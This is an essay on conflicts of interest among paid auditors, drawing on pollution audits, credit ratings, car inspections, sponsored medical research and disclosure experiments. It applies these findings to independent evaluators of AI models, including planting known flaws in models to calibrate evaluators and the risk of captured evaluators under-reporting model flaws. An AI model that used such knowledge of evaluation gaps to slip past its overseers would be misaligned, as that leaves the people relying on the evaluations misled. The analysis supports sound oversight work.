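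Who orders the test also matters. Stahl and Strausz (2017) point out that when sellers pay for certification, buyers have reason to suspect that an uncertified seller is hiding something, but when buyers pay for it, other buyers can infer nothing from its absence. A hospital that commissions its own evaluation sees the result, good or bad, but other hospitals learn from the evaluation only if the hospital publishes it.

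### Where the model breaks down

Someone has to estimate the 80% and the 10%. Merdes and colleagues say a source's reliability can be estimated either by comparing its past reports with what turned out to be true, as manufacturers can do for pregnancy tests, or by asking how well its reports fit what one already believes. A reader who never learns the truth can use only the second method, and one who starts out confident and wrong will then come to trust sources that share the error. Merdes and colleagues argue that models like Bovens and Hartmann's do not solve the problem of learning whether a source is reliable from its reports alone.

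Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, consider several ways to get stronger evidence from an instrument that may be unreliable, including repeating the measurement, testing a different consequence of the same hypothesis, and calibrating the instrument. One can calibrate a model's evaluators by planting known flaws in the model and measuring how many they catch. But a single catch rate can mislead, since the AI investigator in *AuditBench* nearly always found some planted flaws and almost never found others. A hospital needs the rate for the specific flaw it fears, and nobody can measure that rate for a flaw that nobody has thought of.

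The example also assumes that capture does not depend on whether the model is unsafe. Bovens and Hartmann make the same assumption about witnesses, and it is usually sensible, because the safety of vaccines doesn't affect whether a stranger on social media is honest. But a developer that knows its model is unsafe has more reason to pressure the evaluator. Suppose the chance of capture is 80% when the model is unsafe and 20% when it is safe. Capture is now less common overall, at 32%, yet the risk after a clean report is 18.6%, up from 13.6%. The report is nearly uninformative because capture is more likely when the model is unsafe, which is when an honest report would have mattered.

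"Safe" and "unsafe" are also crude categories. A captured evaluator could report a few minor faults to look independent, so the argument that adverse reports remain strong evidence applies only to findings that would really hurt the developer.

### When reputation keeps a paid certifier honest

The 50% chance of capture was only an assumption. Economists have tried to work out what makes capture more or less likely by modelling certifiers, which are businesses that check the quality of a product for buyers who can't.

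A certifier can leave buyers poorly informed without lying. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows that, under certain conditions, a certifier without competitors profits most by revealing only whether a product passes some minimal standard. Buyers would assume the worst of a product without a certificate, so sellers will pay a lot for one even though it gives buyers very little information. Competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything.

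*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models agencies that rate how likely bonds and other investments are to default, and that can lie. The company selling the investment sees the proposed rating first and pays only if it publishes it. Nobody pays to publish a bad rating, so the agency earns its fee only by giving a good one. It tells the truth if the fee is smaller than the value of the business it would lose if caught, multiplied by the chance of being caught. Suppose the fee is $1 million and the agency's future business is worth $20 million. If the chance of being caught is 10%, lying costs $2 million on average and the agency stays honest. If the chance is 3%, lying costs $600,000 on average and the agency inflates the rating.

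It follows that ratings should be most inflated in booms, when few investments fail and more investors take ratings at face value, and that agencies should be more generous to large and regular customers. The condition suggests that reputation does much more to keep AI evaluators honest about some claims than about others. A false clean report on a sepsis alert could come to light within months, while a false assurance about a rare catastrophe might go undetected for decades. Bolton and colleagues also assume that after a default, investors can tell whether the agency lied or made an honest mistake. But an AI evaluator could usually say that its tests had missed the problem, and outsiders would find that hard to disprove.

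In Bolton and colleagues' model, a higher fee is a bigger reward for lying, because the agency earns today's fee only by giving a good rating. This is compatible with the finding in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) that honest certification requires high prices. In Strausz's model, a producer pays either a set price for an honest report or a bribe for a false one, so a higher price, up to a point, makes the future income from staying honest worth more relative to the bribe. In the simplest case, where checking costs nothing and a bribe is worth its full value to the certifier, the certifier stays honest only if it values next period's income at about 85% or more of this period's. If bribes have to take a roundabout form that halves their value, about 74% is enough.

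Strausz also counts it as capture when a certifier skips the work. A German laboratory performed 40,000 unsound tests for mad cow disease, apparently to cut costs, and in January 2002 the government had to recall the meat of 26,000 cattle.

The models differ on whether competition between certifiers helps. Strausz thinks one certifier with all the future business can stay honest more easily than several who share it. Bolton and colleagues also find that a single agency can serve the market better than two, because a seller with two agencies can choose to publish only the better rating. In Lizzeri's model, certifiers can withhold information but cannot lie, so competition only pushes them to reveal more. More evaluators would therefore help most where developers cannot hide results and evaluators have little to gain by slanting them.

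Bolton and colleagues conclude that sellers should pay the agency before they see the rating, which removes its reason to inflate the rating. They also want agencies to disclose every rating, to stop sellers from hiding bad ones. But an agency that has already been paid has less reason to work hard, so they suggest that someone should oversee its methods too.

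## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

Economic models predict that a certifier will report too favourably on the company that controls its income, unless it has more to lose by being caught. This is difficult to test on real auditors, because researchers need to know what an honest auditor would have reported. They have tested it, or come close, for factory pollution, bonds, car exhausts and medicines.

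### A trial with polluting factories

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to hire an environmental auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the factory's waste water and boiler smoke, and sends a report to the factory and the state regulator. Factories choose their auditors from those the regulator has certified, and pay them directly.

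The formal safeguards were strict. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. Yet the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

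Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator. It covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose about half of the plants at random for a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

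1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

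Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants that were under the old system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' measurements under both systems.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust and droplets in smoke, but rechecks showed that 59% were over it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the recheck readings. The auditors also reported fewer very low readings than the rechecks showed, perhaps because it was cheaper to write down a figure just under the limit than to measure how clean a plant was. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

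A clean report on particulates was therefore almost no evidence that a plant was within the limit. Out of 100 plants, auditors passed 93, but rechecks showed that 59 of the 100 were over the limit. Even if all 7 plants that failed the audit were over the limit, so were 52 of the 93 that passed. A pass would lower the chance that a plant was over the limit from 59% to 56% at best.

The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit. They still understated pollution on average, but by about 70% less. Some false reporting probably continued, since 39% of the auditors' particulate readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the rechecks.

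Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, 15 of them in the second year. They were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading was within the limit when they worked under the new system, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest firms. They could evidently do accurate work, and did more of it when the factory was no longer their customer and someone might check their work.

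The new system also led factories to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants under both systems and found it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new one (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the difference fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

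The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. They probably did so because they had the most to fear from honest reports. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in less than 10% of cases where a reading was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

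Every plant in the new system got the whole package, so the trial can't isolate the effect of changing who chose and paid the auditor. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on one another. If factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with occasional rechecks. If auditors earned more but nobody checked their work, they could simply keep the extra money. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which is some separate evidence that the bonus had an effect. But the researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else could have caused the jump.

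The trial also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the auditors might have started colluding with the people who rechecked their work. The researchers put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive.

### When the borrower pays for its own credit rating

A bond is a loan that investors can buy and sell. Borrowers with better credit ratings pay less interest on their bonds. Rating agencies used to charge the investors who read the ratings, but the largest agencies now charge the borrowers.

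Moody's began charging borrowers for ratings in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged borrowers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose to the same level as Moody's. Anything that made the bonds safer should have raised both agencies' ratings, so it can't explain why S&P caught up.

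The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. It saved a borrower about $51,000 a year in interest, in 1974 dollars. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds where it had more reason to please the borrower, which Jiang and colleagues identified by higher expected fees or lower credit quality. This pattern is hard to explain unless the fees influenced the ratings. But a higher rating isn't necessarily less accurate, since S&P could have been too strict before. The study also covers only one change at one agency, half a century ago.

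A study that Duflo and colleagues cite examined one agency's ratings of securities made from bundled debts. The team that monitored ratings after they were issued was more accurate than the team that dealt with the business side, and the gap between them predicted which securities the agency would later downgrade. Both teams worked for the agency, so it evidently had better judgment available than its ratings showed.

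Making investors pay again would not necessarily solve the problem. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency that charges investors, tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher interest. Investors such as insurers have to hold more capital against bonds with poor ratings, so some of them would like risky, high-interest bonds to be rated well. An agency they pay may then have reason to please them instead of the bonds' issuers.

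The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends charging borrowers for ratings, concluding that this gives investors a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It points out that even among the mortgage-backed securities at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis, higher-rated investments defaulted less often over ten years than lower-rated ones. The ratings therefore contained real information, but agencies can rank investments correctly and still make all of them look too safe. Such ratings would help an investor judge which of two bonds is riskier, but not whether either is safe enough to buy.

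### More competition between raters

A rating agency may not win business by being more accurate than a lenient competitor, because its customers are borrowers, who may prefer leniency. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) studied the growth of a third agency, Fitch. In the typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Fitch's share grew much faster in some industries than in others, so the researchers could compare them.

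Where Fitch had a larger market share, ratings from Moody's and S&P were higher and less closely related to the interest investors demanded. S&P's ratings also predicted defaults less well. By one estimate, when Fitch's share was low, companies with poor ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with good ratings, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high. Companies' accounts predicted defaults just as well in the industries Fitch entered as elsewhere, which suggests that defaults there were not harder to predict.

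Becker and Milbourn think the most likely explanation is that agencies have less reason to protect their reputations when they have to share future business, which is close to Strausz's argument. Later studies disagree about the basic finding. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no link between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings once they allowed for unobserved differences between industries. But research on Japan, summarised by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2023), found that S&P's ratings there rose relative to those in other countries after American regulators recognised a local competitor. The claim that competition inflates credit ratings is plausible but unsettled.

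The evidence from car inspections is firmer because there is much more of it. Most American states leave exhaust testing to private garages, and car owners choose which garage to use. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed about 28 million tests at 11,423 stations in New York State between 2007 and 2010. On average, 93% of cars passed. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, after the researchers allowed for the car's make, age, mileage and area. This means that, for each additional competitor, just over one in 100 cars that would have failed passed instead.

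Nobody retested the cars, so the researchers inferred leniency from the pass rates. But the other results are consistent with leniency. Nearby competitors made no such difference at the 442 stations that tested only their own fleets and had no customers to lose. Competition had more effect on cars whose results were easier to manipulate, and new stations, which still had to find customers, responded more than established ones.

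New York fixed the price of a car test, so a station earned the same fee whether the car passed or failed. But customers could choose another station next time, and owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the following year. A regular customer could be worth thousands of dollars in repairs. An auditor paid a fixed fee can therefore still have a strong reason to please the person who chooses it.

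Competition is probably only a small part of the problem. Earlier studies of an older kind of test, in California, Mexico and New York, estimated that 20% to 50% of the cars that should fail pass fraudulently, and one more competitor adds little to that share. Removing competitors would not make the remaining stations honest, as long as they still wanted their customers to return.

### Research paid for by the manufacturer

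The most relevant evidence for the hospital comes from its own field, medicine, where companies that make drugs and devices pay for much of the research on them. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, combined the findings of 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies with studies that had other funding. The sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 studies with other funding found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would.

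As with the cancer drug studies that Goldman cites, companies may have sponsored studies of their most promising products. But that would not easily explain why the conclusions of sponsored studies were also less likely to agree with the studies' own results. A hospital that reads only the conclusions would miss this discrepancy.

Cochrane rates the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. Very few papers compared how studies reported harms, and their combined estimate was too uncertain to show a difference either way.

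The sponsored studies did no worse than the others on the usual checks of study design, and they did better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who is getting which treatment. Cochrane concludes that the standard checks for bias can't explain why sponsored studies are more favourable. A reader might find no mistakes in a sponsored study's methods and still be reading a slanted report.

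### Reputation, lawsuits and Enron

Many paid auditors report honestly, and even the Gujarat market had some. A companion paper, *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), compared 17 auditors whose work at the old-system plants the colleges had rechecked. Fifteen of them reported less pollution on average than the rechecks found, although for 8 of those the difference could have been due to chance. The worst understated pollution by 1.5 standard deviations, while a few were accurate.

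Accurate auditors found work even though factories wanted low readings. The researchers suggest that cleaner factories hired them to show the regulator that they had little to hide. The head of the regulator said it knew the good auditors from the bad, and it could check because it inspected about 80% of the plants itself each year. Factories with an auditor at the 75th percentile for accuracy faced 22% fewer costly penalties than those with one at the 25th. More accurate auditors also seemed to earn about 12% more per audit, but with only 17 auditors to compare, that could easily be chance. An honest auditor can apparently make a living if the people who read its reports can tell that it is honest.

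Reputation may have protected credit ratings too. Becker and Milbourn cite a study of Moody's and S&P between 1997 and 2002 in which concern for reputation outweighed the conflict of interest. They also cite evidence that competition improves the work of stock analysts, whom investors pay indirectly. Analysts make short-term predictions, so their clients soon find out who was right. Credit ratings can take longer to check, because a bond may not fall due for ten or twenty years after its first rating.

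Financial auditors can also face lawsuits from investors who lose money, and there is evidence that large fees do not corrupt them. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) studied American companies in financial trouble. An auditor has to warn investors when it seriously doubts that a company will survive the next year. If fees made auditors lenient, those who earned more from a company should have been less likely to give that warning. The study found no such link for audit fees or for fees from other work such as consulting. It suggests that auditors' fear of lawsuits and of losing their reputation outweighed the money.

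This is useful evidence against the idea that a bigger fee always means a more lenient report. But every company in the study chose and paid its own auditor, so the study only compared larger fees with smaller ones. It can't show how often auditors would have given warnings if someone else had hired them. The Gujarat trial came closer to testing that.

People who distrust paid auditors often point to Enron, an American energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding much of its debt. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. After Andersen's staff destroyed Enron documents, a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002, and it stopped auditing public companies. The US Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but the business had already collapsed.

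Enron alone is very weak evidence of how fees usually affect audits. It is famous because its audit failed, but more than 2,000 other public companies also paid Andersen. To learn whether the money mattered, one would have to compare failure rates among high-paying and low-paying clients, including the audits that nobody remembers. Both sides can also use Enron, since critics can point to the $52 million it paid Andersen and defenders can say that Andersen's collapse taught other auditors to be careful. The case does show that the risk of ruin will not deter every auditor.

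Congress responded in 2002 by creating a new body to oversee auditors. Three former heads of the US financial regulator also wanted to require companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt that requirement, and companies continued to choose and pay their own auditors. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no market for outside audits that worked differently.

### What carries over to AI evaluation

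The finding most likely to apply to AI is that the power to choose an auditor can matter even when the fee is fixed. A non-profit that takes no money from an AI developer may still need its permission to test the next model, much as a garage needs its customers to come back. If a central fund paid all AI evaluators but developers still decided whom to let in, evaluators would still be under pressure to be lenient. Having more evaluators could even increase that pressure, because a developer could more easily find a lenient one.

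The sizes of these effects don't carry over to AI evaluation. A hospital shouldn't assume that 29% of AI evaluations are false because 29% of pollution readings in Gujarat were, or that AI evaluators are as honest as American accountants. The best-known AI evaluators may have more to lose than a small testing firm in Surat, but they may also have only a handful of developers to work with, so falling out with one would mean losing a large share of their work.

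Nearly all of this evidence concerns auditors whose customers wanted good news. Some AI evaluators rely on donors who worry about catastrophe, and the studies of factories and garages don't show whether this funding makes their reports too pessimistic. Fazeli's study of Egan-Jones suggests that a rater's bias can follow the wishes of whoever pays, so a hospital should ask whether the developer funds an evaluator and what findings the evaluator's funders hope for.

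Factories in Gujarat cut their pollution when an accurate report could get them closed down. An honest report on an AI model may have less effect if nobody has the power to act on it, though a hospital can still refuse to buy the model.

AI evaluators also have more room to be lenient without lying. In Gujarat, the rules fixed which pollutants to measure and how much of each was legal, so an auditor who wanted to help a dirty factory had to invent numbers. An AI evaluator often chooses the tests and decides what counts as a serious problem. It can pick easy tests, report the results accurately and describe them favorably. Rechecking its numbers would find no errors, just as Cochrane's standard checks did not explain the slant in sponsored research.

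The Gujarat trial worked mainly because someone else could measure the pollution again. Some AI findings can be checked the same way. If an evaluator reports that a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice in 3% of 1,000 test conversations, a second evaluator with the same tests and the same version of the chatbot should get a similar figure. But nobody can check the chance that a model will one day cause a disaster by measuring it again, so a second team can only add its own estimate.

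Another way to check an auditor, which Duflo and colleagues mention from a theoretical paper, is to secretly change what the auditor is supposed to measure and see whether the auditor reports the change. They didn't need to do this, because pollution varies on its own and the colleges could measure it. Similarly, flaws planted in an AI model could show whether an evaluator reports a serious problem when the developer would rather it didn't, provided the evaluator can't tell a planted flaw from a real one.

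## Do disclosure and professional rules cure a conflict of interest?

In economic models of certification, auditors slant a report deliberately, when the fee outweighs the risk of getting caught. Some of the auditors in Gujarat probably did this. But people can also slant their judgments without noticing, and the threat of punishment means little to someone who feels they have done nothing wrong. Professions usually respond to conflicts of interest by making members disclose them or by banning the worst ones.

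### How honest people become biased

In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006), Moore, Tetlock and colleagues call the gradual corruption of honest professionals "moral seduction". They argue that most auditors don't realise how much their ties to clients have influenced them. Even when people are trying to be fair, they look harder for flaws in evidence they dislike than in evidence they like. Auditors also seldom value a company from scratch. Instead, they decide whether to accept its figures, and people are more willing to approve someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves.

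Small concessions can then grow. One year, an auditor lets a company use an accounting practice at the edge of the rules. The next year the company goes slightly past the edge, and an auditor who objects would have to explain why last year's accounts were acceptable. In the third year the auditor approves a clear violation, hoping the company will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth, the auditor and the company are both hiding what they did. At every stage, objecting would immediately anger the client and lose the auditor income, while any penalty for going along would come much later, if at all. Moore and colleagues hypothesize that this is partly how Arthur Andersen came to approve Enron's accounts. An AI evaluator who accepted a weak test for one model could similarly find it awkward to reject the same test for the next.

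If bias is mostly unconscious, it leaves little evidence. In 2000 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, held hearings on whether consulting work was corrupting auditors. Its commissioners wanted an email or memo proving that an auditor had knowingly slanted a report, and the industry replied that nobody had shown a single audit to be tainted. Moore and colleagues answer that an auditor with no corrupt intent would never write such a memo. That may be right, but the lack of memos doesn't show that auditors were unconsciously biased, so that claim needs other evidence.

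Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from a large American accounting firm five difficult accounting problems. Half read that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half that they worked for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounting 29% of the time and the second group 21%. The gap is modest, and if the role made no difference, chance alone would produce one this large about 4 times in 100. But the roles were hypothetical, and nobody's income depended on the answer. The auditors also had reason to be careful, because they had recently come from Arthur Andersen after its collapse and had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias".

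A second experiment measured how far a role can shift a valuation. The researchers put 112 paid volunteers into groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. Everyone read the same information about a company for sale. The agents reviewed their clients' valuations, much as an auditor would, and advised them on the price. Each agent then privately gave the researchers an estimate of the company's true value, and earned a bonus if it was within $3 million of an expert panel's estimate, which was $14 million. The sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents estimated $9.8 million.

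The agents knew their role had influenced them but underestimated how much. Sellers' agents thought it had raised their estimates by about $0.9 million, and buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by about $0.1 million. Together, these effects account for only about $1 million of the $7.8 million gap. In a third experiment, every agent earned a flat fee, and the gap was still more than $5 million. More than half of those agents bet they had come within $1.5 million of the experts, but only a quarter had.

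A flat fee therefore doesn't make people impartial once they have taken a side. But the agents' job was more partisan than an auditor's should be, because they were helping one party get a good price. They were most like a firm that advises a company and then audits it.

### Why a warning may not be enough

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosing a conflict of interest can make matters worse, even though disclosure should let readers correct for the conflict. The experiment, which Cain's dissertation of the same title describes in detail, involved 147 students. Some of them had to estimate the value of coins in a jar after seeing it for about ten seconds from three feet away. Advisers, who had examined the jar closely, gave them a suggested figure. The estimators earned more for being accurate. Some advisers did too, but others earned more if the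 estimator guessed too high. In one of the groups with this conflict, the advice came with a clear note about how the adviser was paid.

The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| How the adviser was paid | Average advice | Average estimate | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| For accuracy, disclosed | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 |
| For high estimates, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 |
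| For high estimates, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure raised the advice by $4, but the gap between the advice and the estimate grew by only about $2.50. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may have exaggerated more because they felt entitled to after warning the listener, or because they expected the listener to discount the advice and inflated it to compensate.

One weakness of the experiment is that the students tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice sometimes brought them closer to the truth. The average estimate after disclosure was almost exactly right, although individual estimates were further off. Cain and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the prices of real houses that had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $204,000 on average. Those paid for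 high estimates suggested about $236,000 when they did not disclose this and $255,000 when they did. This time, listeners discounted the advice significantly once they knew about the conflict.

Discounting by the right amount is difficult, because a number influences people even when they know they shouldn't trust it. In another experiment that Cain describes, students estimated figures such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Warning them that the suggestion came from someone who wanted to push their answer up or down made no measurable difference.

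### When disclosure helps

In other experiments, disclosure has worked better. Cain and Banker (2020) review several of them in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* In one, disclosure reduced bias when listeners learned the right answers afterwards and advisers could build a reputation. In another, it worked when listeners could punish bad advice. Cain and Banker object that in both experiments the advisers knew the range in which the true answer lay, so anyone who advised a figure outside it was plainly lying. A doctor who prescribes too many opioids, by contrast, may sincerely think that patients need them. Cain is defending his own earlier work here, but the distinction between lying and sincere misjudgment matters for AI. Disclosure might deter an evaluator from inventing results, but not from sincerely judging a worrying result to be minor.

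Disclosure may even undo the benefit of reputation. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) reports a laboratory experiment in which advisers gave less biased advice when they had a reputation to protect, but the bias returned with disclosure.

Professional norms may explain some of the disagreement. In *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, Sah (2019) found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers thought the norm was to put clients first, and increased it when they thought the norm was to look after themselves. Cain and Banker reply that in some of Sah's experiments the medical advisers knew which option was better and the financial advisers did not, which may explain the difference instead. AI evaluation is a young profession whose norms are still forming, so disclosure could either reduce or increase evaluators' bias.

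Disclosure seems most useful when people can avoid the conflict. *Nothing to Declare* reports three experiments with real money in which disclosure deterred advisers from accepting conflicts they could refuse. An AI evaluator can refuse a developer's shares or consulting work, and will have more reason to if it must publish its ties, as under the AI Evaluator Forum's disclosure standard. But it can't as easily avoid needing the developer's permission to test a model.

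Disclosure also helps only if the reader can act on it. *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest* (Rose, Sah and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial with 1,903 patients, some of whom received a letter about their doctor's financial ties before an appointment. The letters made patients more aware of the ties but did not measurably change their trust in the doctor. It is hard to look for another doctor while ill. A hospital choosing an evaluator for a sepsis alert can use the information more easily, provided that more than one evaluator is available.

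Disclosure laws have had mixed effects on the financial ties they make public. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* cites research finding that a federal law requiring drug companies to report their payments to doctors had little effect on the average payment, though companies paid fewer doctors and paid those doctors more.

### The rules that financial auditors follow

American regulators tried disclosure first in financial auditing. From 1978, companies had to reveal how much non-audit work they bought from their auditors, but the SEC dropped the requirement in 1982 because it thought investors had little use for the information. By 1999 such work brought in 66% of the major accounting firms' revenue. The SEC proposed strict limits on it in 2000, but the firms lobbied against them and the SEC settled for making companies disclose the fees. After the scandals at Enron and the telephone company WorldCom,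 Congress banned much of this work in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

The stated aim of the SEC's independence rule, *Qualifications of accountants* (2014, 17 CFR § 210.2-01), is that auditors should be independent of their clients "both in fact and in appearance". Under its general test, an auditor is not independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that the auditor could not be impartial. The rule also restricts particular ties between auditors and clients.

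**Owning shares.** An auditor who owns part of a company loses money if a critical report lowers its share price, so the rule limits such investments. The rule is clear, but in January 2000 it emerged that partners at PricewaterhouseCoopers were regularly breaking it. In *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, Bazerman and Lowenstein told the SEC that few of the partners had complied even though they knew regulators would be checking their investments.

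A firm that earns more from consulting for a client than from auditing it may fear losing the larger contract if it criticises the client's accounts. It may also have to audit its own work. The 2002 law's ban on selling other services to audit clients left out tax services and let regulators grant exemptions. It is unclear how much the ban has helped, because researchers disagree about whether consulting fees bias audits. Moore and colleagues cite studies on both sides, and the study of struggling companies described earlier found no link.

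Rotating audit partners should interrupt the slide from small concessions to large ones, because a new partner has no past decisions to defend. The law requires the lead partner to change every five years but lets the firm stay. Moore and colleagues would prefer to change the firm, since a new partner inherits the firm's earlier approvals and its wish to keep the client. They cite studies in which audits got worse as the auditor's relationship with the client grew longer. But Gujarat already required factories to change auditors after three years, and its audit reports were still unreliable, presumably because the next auditor wanted the factory's business too. A new auditor also has to learn how the company works.

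Auditors who hope to work for a client have a reason to please its managers. The 2002 law imposes a one-year cooling-off period on some moves from an audit firm to the top executive and finance jobs at a company it audits. Moore and colleagues think this rule is far too narrow, because auditors at every level take jobs with clients.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created, inspects audits and can punish auditors. Its inspectors can discover that an auditor skipped a step or broke a rule. They will find it harder to fault an auditor who considered several permissible valuations and honestly preferred the one that suited the client.

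Congress introduced several of these reforms at once, so it is hard to measure what each one achieved. Firms may also fail to follow the rules. The SEC amended its independence rule in 2020 without considering whether firms were complying with the existing one, according to *Evaluating the Modernized SEC Rules Governing Auditor Independence* (2022), an article from TXCPA, the Texas accountants' society.

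### What a ban on ties can cost

Many accountants think that professional standards can control most conflicts of interest. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants tells its members to be free of conflicts and never to subordinate their judgment to others. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, says the institute accepts that auditors face pressure but holds that they can be independent enough for people to rely on them. Sah's results suggest that such norms can make a difference. But professionals' confidence in their own integrity is little evidence that they are unbiased. Doctors strongly deny that gifts from drug companies affect their prescribing, despite ample evidence that the gifts do.

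Defenders of the profession have a stronger argument about expertise. The people with the most ties to a subject often know it best, and a firm that has advised a company for years may understand its accounts better than any newcomer. AI has the same problem. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) report in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the staff of the leading developers. They also warn that people who share a social circle may share blind spots.

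A biased expert can still be more useful than an impartial novice. The earlier arithmetic showed this for a skilled evaluator who might be captured, and the same is true of one whose ties only make it more lenient. Suppose the evaluator who catches 80% of unsafe models excuses a quarter of the problems it would otherwise have reported. It then passes 8 of the 20 unsafe models and 74 of the 80 safe ones, so a model with a clean report has a 9.8% chance of being unsafe. With an honest evaluator who catches only 30% of unsafe models, that chance is 16.3%.

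Nobody needs to own shares in a developer to test its models, so there is little reason to allow it, and a ban would exclude very little expertise. Barring everyone who has ever worked for a developer would exclude much more, because many of those people know where its models are likely to fail. An evaluator with enough other staff could instead keep them off tests of their former employer's models for a few years.

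Accounting researchers have disagreed about how much evidence reform needs. Nelson wanted to trust the profession and collect more data before reforming it. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006), in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, replied that doing nothing was riskier than reform. Their argument is stronger for bans that exclude few competent people, but Nelson's caution makes more sense when a rule would exclude many.

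Moore and colleagues don't think anyone could remove every conflict of interest at a reasonable cost. They would also change whom auditors answer to. People are more critical of their own reasoning when they must justify it to experts whose respect they need and whose opinions they can't guess, but an auditor usually knows what the client wants to hear. Arthur Andersen had an internal group of specialists to hold its auditors to high standards, but the firm's leaders overruled that group's advice on Enron.

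## In what ways do AI evaluators depend on the developers they judge?

The rules on auditor independence are written for auditors who are paid by the companies they audit. Some of the best-known AI evaluators refuse developers' money, which makes them more financially independent than accounting firms. But they still need developers to give them access, and because the field is small, they often know the people whose work they judge.

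### Money and donors

Evaluators disagree about whether to take payment. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be "fairly compensated for their work", as they are in older industries. Apollo asks its clients to pay a market price. Apollo has rules on conflicts of interest, but a developer that pays it still has some of the influence that a Gujarat factory had over its auditor.

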